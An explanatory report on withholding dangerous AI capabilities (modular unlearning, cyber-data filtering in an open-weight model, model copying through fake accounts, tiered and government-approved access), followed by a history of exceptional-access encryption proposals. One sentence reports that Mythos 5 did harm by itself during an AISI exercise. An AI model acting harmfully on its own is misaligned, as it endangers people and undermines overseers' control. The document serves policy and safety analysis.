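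The removal also resisted retraining better in larger models, but this finding is weaker than it looks. Models of every size were retrained on the same half a million tokens, which was about 1.3 percent of the original training text on each sensitive subject for the 800-million-weight model but only about 0.2 percent for the largest. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in training models with 400 million weights, GRAM removed subjects better than filtering or LoRA adapters did. Filtering treated all the unlabelled text as general text, so a good deal of virology and cybersecurity stayed in the training data. Filtering and LoRA adapters both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, where lower means better removal. GRAM, which trained the core and all the modules on unlabelled text, scored 0.60. Its score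 on general text was slightly worse, 0.96 against 0.99.

This is an advantage because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the result, though they haven't tested this directly. But in their experiment, the unlabelled half was much like the labelled half. A real classifier would be more likely to miss documents that don't look dangerous, such as a general chemistry paper with one worrying paragraph, and a module trained on obvious examples might absorb those less well.

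### What GRAM would change for a provider

Anyone who gets past Fable's filters can use the full capability. If the public version ran without its cybersecurity module, they could use only what the core had learned. The provider would still need only one set of weights, which removes the main practical objection to offering a version with the capability unlearned alongside the original. A developer could also delete the modules before publishing a model's weights.

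A provider could also turn a module partly on. When the virology module's output was multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, performance on virology rose gradually as the number increased, and general performance did not change. A partial setting might suit a medical student, but nobody has shown that it would withhold the dangerous knowledge specifically, rather than an equal share of all virology knowledge.

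The biggest limitation that Roland and colleagues acknowledge is that capabilities can be entangled. If a dangerous skill relies on much the same knowledge as a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues give an example from biology, where a model might learn enough from general sources to help with a weapon. Filtering out all those sources would make the model useless to ordinary biologists. Routing might reduce this loss of usefulness, but it can't eliminate it.

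The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, and nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. The core might learn some of the modules' capabilities during that training. They add that GRAM would complicate production, which developers may prefer to avoid.

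They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a dangerous task. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. A model that predicts such papers badly might still be good at finding flaws in code, since it learned to program from the general data. That would undermine the method for cybersecurity, and there is some evidence on this from a much larger model.

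### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

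Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent. So the removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

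The removal put K3.1 Pro behind a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have been ahead. By that measure, Moonshot met its stated aim. But a model that can exploit four out of five flaws in a test is still very useful to an attacker.

The most natural explanation is that exploit writing depends heavily on general skills that ordinary software work teaches, such as reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about what will go wrong, running experiments and keeping going when they fail. Something similar may happen in biology, where Anthropic's strongest models learned to predict the assembly of viral shells without being explicitly trained to do so. If so, filtering will work better against dangerous projects that require rare facts than against those a capable generalist could figure out.

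Another explanation is that the base model had already learned about hacking and later training only brought that knowledge out. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so this may be what happened. In that case, the result is weak evidence about the effect of filtering the data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and may have more in common with the failures of unlearning.

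K3 is some evidence that a model can have strong general ability without equally strong hacking skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports strong general scores but weak results on exploits. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Claude, whose classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so that K3 saw few examples of them. A White House science adviser has accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way. If this explanation is right, the gap in the training data limited K3's hacking skill. Even so, NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which in June had been the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

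Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show how much hacking material K3's base model had already been trained on or how much the filter missed. It also doesn't show how easily someone with the weights could restore the missing 9.5 points by retraining. A better test would train two large models from scratch, one with the cyber material and one without, and then retrain both on the same small set of exploits. Training two models of this size would be extremely expensive, which is probably why nobody has published such a test.

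## How long can a capability be withheld, and who goes without?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and since then anyone with enough computers has been able to run it without asking permission. A provider can withhold a capability only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. Tiered access therefore delays malicious users, but it also denies the capability to some people who would have used it well.

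### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the date each open model's weights became public with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that had the same score on a general index of ability. K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

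Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months for early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests probably better predict how it will do on new work. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

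In hacking, open models seem to be further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. Each attempt at the network attack cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

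In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Barry's measure differs from AISI's, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

If open models lag by six to seven months, one matching Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners got in April, was due in October or November, and one matching Mythos 5 is due around the turn of the year. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a slightly longer forecast of 6 to 12 months for many other companies to have models of this class, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

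Progress is too irregular for such dates to be reliable. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI cautioned that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat them. A developer can also hold a model back, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

Not everyone can run a model as soon as its weights are published. A model with 3 trillion weights needs expensive machines, which a criminal group can rent but most curious amateurs won't. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

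### Copying a model through its answers

One reason the gap stays short is that a rival can learn from a closed model without ever seeing its weights. The rival sends it a great many prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce them. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the closed model's answer, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the rival's model gives to that answer. This is a form of distillation, the technique that Lee and colleagues used to make unlearning sturdier. The main difference is that a rival usually sees only the text of each answer, and not how likely the closed model thought every other word was.

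Copying can save a lot of expensive work. A model that learns to solve hard programming problems by trial and error may fail many times before it finds a good solution, while a model that copies is given one. The rival still needs a capable model to start from and plenty of chips to train it. It also needs many answers to copy, which is why the companies that Anthropic accused in February used thousands of false accounts.

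A rival model trained on another model's answers learns mainly what those answers contain. If a filter blocks exploit writing, the rival collects few examples of it, which may be why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits. So filters may slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as its direct misuse. But an account with the filters lifted would supply the examples the rival lacks. Providers therefore have another reason to limit how much each trusted user can do, even if none of them attacks anyone.

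It is unclear how many months rivals save by copying. They also read published research and hire one another's staff, so a provider that stopped all copying would lengthen the gap but not make it permanent.

### The case for a head start

Suppose a program has had an unnoticed flaw for years. Criminals may find it once they have a strong enough model. If the maintainers get the same model six months earlier, they can find the flaw first, write a patch and persuade people to install it. The criminals' model will then be of little use for exploiting that flaw.

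This works only if all of those steps fit into the gap and defenders and attackers find mostly the same flaws. Such overlap is less likely if attackers end up with a stronger model than the defenders had.

By June, Glasswing partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

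Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of a partner that also repaired what it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls the code and can send updates straight to users, so it could release fixes without waiting for anyone else.

Even when a flaw is repaired quickly, attackers may have time to exploit it, because Firefox's source code is public and a fix can appear there before users receive the update. Epoch AI lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attack needed only one click from the victim. Turning a fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but people with an open model can do it using the defenders' own work, and withholding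 Mythos does not prevent that. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

### The repair record

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often have to write the patches. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the flaws its models have found in such software, and the table compares that record on two dates. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the record on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026).

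| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. In May, Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably left out unpatched bugs, which at the time were 455 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported.

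VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind these totals, just 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when that article appeared on 11 November.

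KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why VulnCheck's figure is 217 and Anthropic's is 629. VulnCheck used the status shown in the ledger, while Anthropic included every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products in the same post. More importantly, the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and patch quietly, so it doesn't show how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws remain.

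One of VulnCheck's criticisms seems mistaken. VulnCheck took a jump in the number of duplicates in the ledger, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is evidence only of untidy records.

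Some reports in the backlog describe flaws that don't exist. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet judged the other nine. False reports make the repair rate look worse than it is because there is nothing to patch, but maintainers still have to read them.

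VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The figure is equally consistent with a successful head start, in which most people patched before attackers took an interest. It is even weaker evidence about unpublished flaws.

Anthropic accepts that repair is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported that the company's staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. In May, some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. Its new scanner lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which removes the queue at Anthropic but gives volunteers more work.

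The head start therefore seems to have helped organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it much more than it helped volunteers. Similarly, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Withholding a capability for another few months would help more if someone paid maintainers to write patches during that time.

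### Who goes without

In June Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, so even if only 100,000 needed access, 499 out of every 500 did not have it.

Anthropic chose partners for their reach, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but no small firm could qualify. Small firms benefit when Microsoft patches Windows, but nobody at Microsoft is looking for flaws in a local clinic's booking system. Independent researchers had to wait until October to apply for access to Mythos, and they still can't use OpenAI's strongest model with reduced safeguards unless they have an employer that qualifies.

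Access has also depended on nationality. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. Ten days after Anthropic announced them, the export controls that led to Fable 5's suspension barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 too, wherever they lived. US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners. A power company in an allied country could therefore lose access without doing anything wrong.

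The same rule would have divided security teams inside the United States. An Indian citizen working at an American bank could not have used the model, but an American colleague could have. The rule did not affect staff born abroad who had become US citizens. Citizenship is a poor substitute for the checks the bank has already made on both employees, and security teams that lose members to the rule will find and fix fewer flaws.

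People without access can use open models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and says a ransomware group can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points seem right, since an open model is valuable to defenders who have been refused a better one but is available to attackers on the same day.

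### Government approval of customers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework under which the government can spend up to 30 days examining the most advanced AI models for national security risks before their public release. ABC News reported that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials had not finished developing the framework.

Later that month the administration went further and approved individual customers. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the government had approved. There were about 20, and OpenAI did not name them. It said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", and called the arrangement a temporary step towards a wider release, which followed in July.

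Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that government appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight," in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

There is still a good case for some government role. A developer earns money from releasing a model, but other people bear most of the damage from misuse. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are planning attacks, and a government can compare models from several companies. David Sacks, who had defended the June controls, argued that Anthropic had alarmed officials in Washington by describing Mythos as something close to a cyber weapon. A company that gives such a warning cannot reasonably expect officials to leave every decision to it.

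Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, through what it calls a "durable, transparent process". These arguments support government testing and published rules much better than they support a private list of 20 customers. A firm left off such a list has no requirements it could meet to get on it, and no obvious way to appeal.

Government control has the same time limit as a company's. According to The Next Web, the White House framework reportedly does not cover open models so far. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, and an American ban would not have stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights anyway. The government can therefore delay the strongest American models, but not the open ones that follow them.

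*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that when the United States limits access, other countries have a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Some had started building their own models before June. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Few countries could afford to match Mythos, so the more likely response is to rely on Chinese open models, which no foreign government can switch off once downloaded.

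### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer could avoid choosing among customers by keeping its strongest model to itself. Anthropic partly did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to Glasswing partners but not to the public. It explained in May that no company had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. A developer that also doubted its partners' security could have kept the model from them too.

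Restricting a model to internal use would eliminate false accounts and careless customers, and rivals would have no answers to copy. But someone could still steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, and the model could do harm by itself, as Mythos 5 did during AISI's exercise. Outsiders would also find it harder to notice any of this.

It would also be the most unequal arrangement, since only the developer's own staff would have the capability. The company could still scan other people's software and send them the results, as Anthropic does for open-source projects, but the maintainers would have the same trouble keeping up, without the model to help them write patches. Meanwhile, other developers would go on publishing weights, and defenders might first encounter a model that strong when somebody used it against them.

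## What did exceptional-access proposals promise, and what did security analysts find?

Since 1993 officials and engineers have proposed many forms of exceptional access, meant to let the police read encrypted data with a warrant while keeping out criminals and foreign spies. Security researchers have objected to nearly all of them.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a very large number, can read it. In end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation have the keys needed to read it. Each phone has a public key, which it can give to anyone, and a private key, which stays on the phone. If somebody encrypts a message with Alice's public key, only her private key can unscramble it. The company running the service passes the message along but can't read it, so it has little to give police who have a warrant. Phones also encrypt the files they store, using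 a key that normally depends on the owner's passcode.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party stores copies of the decryption keys. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the programme as voluntary and promised that only officials with legal authority for a wiretap could get the keys.

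Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains the design. Each chip had its own secret key, U, which the government split into two shares, one for each of two agencies. The police needed both:

U = U₁ ⊕ U₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two binary strings and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the shares are random, one share alone reveals nothing about U, so a corrupt official at one agency couldn't listen to anyone's calls. At the start of each call, the chip sent a small packet containing that call's key, encrypted with U. Police who had recorded the packet could get the shares from both agencies, combine them to recover U, and then decrypt the call.

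US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The government offered easier exports for products with the Clipper chip. It also persuaded AT&T to put the chip in a telephone device that the company had planned to sell without escrow. In addition, the government agreed to buy many of the devices at over $1,000 each. No other company made a full product based on the system.

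Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a related chip supplied by the National Security Agency. In 1994 he found that the chip's standard interface was enough to let a user keep the strong encryption while sending a packet that was useless to the police.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly pointed out that Blaze's method didn't let anyone listen to other people's calls and, quoting his own draft, that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a phone call. It also said that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to use a device without Clipper. That is a strange defence of a system for listening to criminals, because it implies that Clipper would mostly catch those who didn't know or didn't care that the police could listen.

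### Key recovery

The government's next proposals, called "key recovery", let private companies hold the keys. Cranor and Wright write in *Influencing Software Usage* that export rules gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the government routinely licensed strong encryption only if it included key recovery. The industry opposed the idea at first, but more than 30 companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to promote it.

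In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), eleven cryptographers and security researchers studied what governments were asking for rather than any one design. The main requirements were that police could get keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user finding out, and for messages in transit as well as stored files.

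The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. Within the two hours, a company holding keys would have to confirm that the officer was real, check the court order, identify the right user, find the key, send it securely and record what it had done. This would leave little time to investigate a suspicious request. Someone who stole an officer's digital signature could also forge requests for many other keys.

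Dividing each key among several companies would make insider abuse harder, which is why Clipper split its keys between two agencies. But Abelson and colleagues estimated that splitting a key in half would at least double the cost of holding it, and someone would still have to reassemble it, which creates another opportunity for theft.

Officials argued that key recovery would also serve businesses, because many already kept spare keys. A company needs a spare key for its stored files in case an employee loses the original, but it has no use for the key to a phone call that has ended. A manager who knows the staff can also tell fairly easily whether a request for a key is genuine, and the employee can object if it isn't. The government's version kept the request secret from the key's owner, who therefore couldn't object.

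Abelson and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how to build a secure system on this scale. This was an engineering judgement, not a proof. In the second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), they called their own main finding "substantively unchallenged" after a year. In 2000, under pressure from industry and some allies, the US government abandoned key escrow and relaxed its export controls.

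### The FBI's case and "Keys under doormats"

In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in a way that even Apple could not undo. James Comey, then the FBI's director, warned that this would put evidence out of reach even when a judge had approved a search. He said the FBI wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and argued that designing access into a product from the start was safer than improvising after a crime.

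This is a serious argument. Courts can authorise the police to search a house or tap a telephone, and most people accept that. It isn't obvious that a phone should be exempt, especially when it belongs to a murder victim or contains pictures of an abused child. The police now have far more data from other sources, such as location records, but it may not include the message they need.

The FBI's predictions had been wrong before, however. In 1992 one of its units warned that within three years at most 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none.

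At a National Academies workshop, the FBI's James Baker said that encryption had made investigations harder but that the bureau did not intend to impose a particular solution. Avoiding a mandate for one technology may have been sensible, but it left critics with no design to test. Fifteen researchers, including all eleven from 1997, therefore examined the general idea of exceptional access. Their paper, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), makes four main arguments.

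The first concerns forward secrecy. In older systems, one long-lasting private key often protected the keys to every message. A spy could record encrypted messages for years, steal that private key, and read them all. With forward secrecy, the devices agree on a new key for each session and destroy it afterwards, so stealing a long-lasting key later doesn't expose old messages.

Key escrow undoes this. In a common design, the sender transmits three things:

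E(M, K), E(K, recipient), E(K, escrow agent)

Here M is the message, K is the key for that session, and E(x, k) means x encrypted with the key k. Even if both phones delete K, the third item still contains a copy of it. Anyone who has recorded the traffic and steals the escrow agent's private key can read every message sent this way.

Exceptional access would also undermine authenticated encryption, which uses the same key to keep a message secret and to check that nobody has altered it. Police who have that key can forge messages as well as read them. Developers could go back to separate keys, but this would double the computing work and create more chances for mistakes. Both objections are technical, so more careful courts or more honest police would not remove them.

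The second argument is that access features would make software more complicated, and more complicated software has more flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test these features, and testing would be harder because the police would normally use them in secret. Mistakes can go unnoticed for years even in short, public designs. Researchers published one well-known protocol in 1978, and nobody found its security flaw until 1995. This objection is also technical, but it is a matter of degree, since companies add complicated features to their products all the time.

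Exceptional access also creates concentrated targets, because someone has to hold keys that open many people's data. A thief who took them would have the same access as the police. Security engineers would normally store such keys offline or divide them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues argue that the demand for quick access makes this impractical. The problem is partly institutional, since the holders could protect the keys much better if the police were willing to wait a week for each one.

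The last argument is about jurisdiction. If an app made in Britain has users in China, must its maker give the Chinese police access? If the answer depends on whether a country respects the rule of law, somebody has to decide which countries qualify. If only a few countries require access, criminals can get their software from other countries. Abelson and colleagues suggest that these conflicts, which better engineering can't resolve, may be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access.

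For messages, the argument from forward secrecy seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. It is much weaker for photos and notes stored on a phone, because the owner wants to keep them, so a key to them has to exist anyway. This may be why some later proposals dealt only with phones that the police had already seized.

### CLEAR

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock one attacker's iPhone, and Apple fought it. A contractor eventually unlocked the phone for a reported $900,000, more than most police forces could afford in an ordinary case.

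The FBI said it had been locked out of 7,775 devices in 2017. In May 2018 it admitted that it had overcounted, and The Washington Post reported the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of phones, although a locked phone doesn't always prevent the police from solving a case.

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, thought engineers had given up on the problem too early. In Ozzie's proposal, called CLEAR, each phone encrypts its unlocking key with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result. Police who have the phone and a court order send this encrypted key to the manufacturer. The manufacturer decrypts it with a private key kept in tamper-resistant hardware, and the phone unlocks. The phone then permanently blocks changes to its contents, which preserves the evidence but makes the phone useless.

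CLEAR answers several of the objections in *Keys under doormats*. It doesn't affect messages in transit, so they keep forward secrecy. It has no central database of users' keys, and a thief with the manufacturer's private key would still need to obtain each phone. CLEAR would also be hard to use secretly, because the owner would notice that the phone no longer worked.

The manufacturer's private key is still a very valuable target. Ozzie replied that companies already protect an equally dangerous key, the one that marks software updates as genuine. Critics answered in Ars Technica's *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (2018) that a company would use the access key much more often, making it much harder to protect. The company would also have to recognise genuine requests from 15,000 American police agencies.

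When Ozzie presented his CLEAR proposal at Columbia University in January 2018, the cryptographer Eran Tromer found during the meeting that an attacker could sometimes get a phone of their choice unlocked. Ozzie accepted this but thought it was fixable. Bellovin (2018) was more pessimistic in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal*. Techdirt's *Software Legend Ray Ozzie Thinks He Can Safely Backdoor Encryption* quotes him explaining that several well-known cryptographers had heard the proposal the previous May and missed the problem.

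One flaw in an early design is weak evidence that no such design can work, since engineers also find and fix flaws in ordinary encryption. It is better evidence that a few private presentations are not enough to show a design is safe.

Also in 2018, a committee of the US National Academies published a framework for judging these proposals. Its criteria are how well a scheme would meet investigators' needs; how it would affect security, civil liberties and commerce; what it would cost and who would pay; whether it fits existing law; and how it would work internationally. The committee took investigators' needs seriously but did not assume that an acceptable design existed. *No middle ground* (2018), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the committee had focused overwhelmingly on how governments could get access.

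Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, applied those questions to Ozzie's proposal. They found that phone owners could easily defeat it by installing an app that adds another layer of encryption. Other countries would probably demand unlocking centres on their own territory, which would greatly increase the security risks. They could not answer many of the questions because Ozzie had not worked out the details.

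Bellovin and colleagues called the proposal "a sketch of an idea" and said it would be foolish to base a law on it. They said a finished version might be safe enough, but they didn't find this plausible.

### A silent participant

Later that year, Levy and Robinson (2018), two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. They rejected a global key under government control as "catastrophically dumb" and set out six principles instead. They accepted that the police can't expect access every time and that any solution needs outside review. They also said a person at the company should take part in every request, to limit how often governments use the system.

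Levy and Robinson then suggested that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a group chat or call. The company usually tells each phone who is in a conversation and which public keys to use, so it could supply one more key and suppress the notice that someone had joined. Under British law, both a government minister and an independent judge would have to approve the use of the most intrusive powers. They argued that this would be no more intrusive than a traditional phone tap, and that "you don't even have to touch the encryption".

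This avoids some of the problems with key escrow. Nobody has to store a master key, and adding the police to a chat today wouldn't by itself let them read what people wrote last year. However, encryption protects a conversation only if the users know who is in it.

In May 2019, 47 signatories, including 23 civil society groups, objected on these grounds in an open letter (Franklin and Thompson, 2019, *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal*). They supported the six principles but argued that the proposal violated several of them.

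*Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019) explains that some apps let two people compare a string of digits derived from their public keys. If the digits change, someone may be listening. To hide police who had joined a conversation, the company would have to change the software so that it could mislead users about the digits or about who was present. Everyone would have to install the changed software, so a mistake in it could endanger all users, not just suspects. Other governments could demand to use the feature. The letter also warns that people who stopped trusting updates might turn them off and miss security fixes.

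Levy and Robinson are right that the encryption itself could stay the same. But their fifth principle is that access should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users, and a company would seem to violate it by using its app to lie to users about who is listening.

Levy and Robinson's argument against the main alternative is stronger. Some critics of exceptional access would have the police break into suspects' devices using existing flaws. Levy and Robinson point out that governments would need to keep a stock of unrepaired flaws, while the public expects them to report flaws so that companies can fix them. The leak of EternalBlue shows the danger of keeping such a stock.

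### Scanning photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The plan didn't require giving anyone a decryption key to a whole phone. Each phone would carry a disguised list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, compiled from the databases of child-protection organisations. The phone would compare each photo's fingerprint with the list and attach an encrypted record of the result to the photo.

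Apple could open the records of matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Each match gave Apple one piece of a key, and the pieces revealed nothing until Apple had enough of them. Apple's staff would check the images before reporting the account. Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and 11 others, examines this kind of scanning. Its main objection is that the scanning searches everybody's device without suspicion, whereas a warrant names a target. The technology could also search for things other than abuse images. A government could demand that a company add political pictures to the list, and users couldn't tell, because they can't see what the fingerprints represent. Apple said it would refuse such demands, and planned to use only fingerprints supplied by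 organisations under at least two different governments. The two-government rule would make secret additions harder, but a promise to refuse is of limited use in a country that can change its laws.

The matching was also open to attack. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones and produced different images with the same fingerprint. *SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) notes that someone could also add a picture to the list that looks like abuse material to a human reviewer but has the same fingerprint as something else they secretly want to find.

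The researchers' images didn't disprove Apple's figure of one in a trillion, because Apple's further checks might have caught many false matches. But that figure is much less reassuring if somebody produces false matches on purpose. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

### Making access expensive or slow

By 2019 some people on both sides wanted a narrower debate. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, included former officials and critics of exceptional access. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways*, the group rejected as "straw men" the positions that people should stop looking for ways to give access and that the police can't protect the public without access to everything. The group thought no single approach would suit every technology. It set out principles for judging proposals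 about mobile phones but did not endorse a design.

Some researchers have tried to make access so expensive or laborious that governments can use it only rarely. The idea dates from the 1990s. In partial key escrow, the government holds most of a key and has to guess the remaining *k* bits, which may take up to 2ᵏ guesses. This protection weakens as computers get faster.

Another early scheme let the police decrypt each message with a fixed probability *p*. Their chance of reading at least one of *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 63 percent when *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 100. Wagner and colleagues point out that such a scheme would let the police look into a large share of innocent people's conversations while missing most of what a real suspect wrote.

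In 2018 Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed "crumple zones", named after the parts of a car designed to give way in a crash. Their scheme makes encryption weak enough to break, but only with a great deal of computing. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) reports that a designer could set the cost from $1,000 to $1 million per message, on top of a large initial investment. At $1,000 per message, reading 500 of a suspect's messages would cost $500,000, while reading one message from each of a million people would cost $1 billion.

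Crumple zones remove the concentrated target for thieves because nobody stores a key. They also make mass surveillance very expensive. But Wagner and colleagues object that the scheme doesn't reserve access for the police, so a rich foreign government could also pay to break messages. Breaking a message also leaves no public record. Someone can save a message now and break it when computing is cheaper, which removes part of the benefit of forward secrecy.

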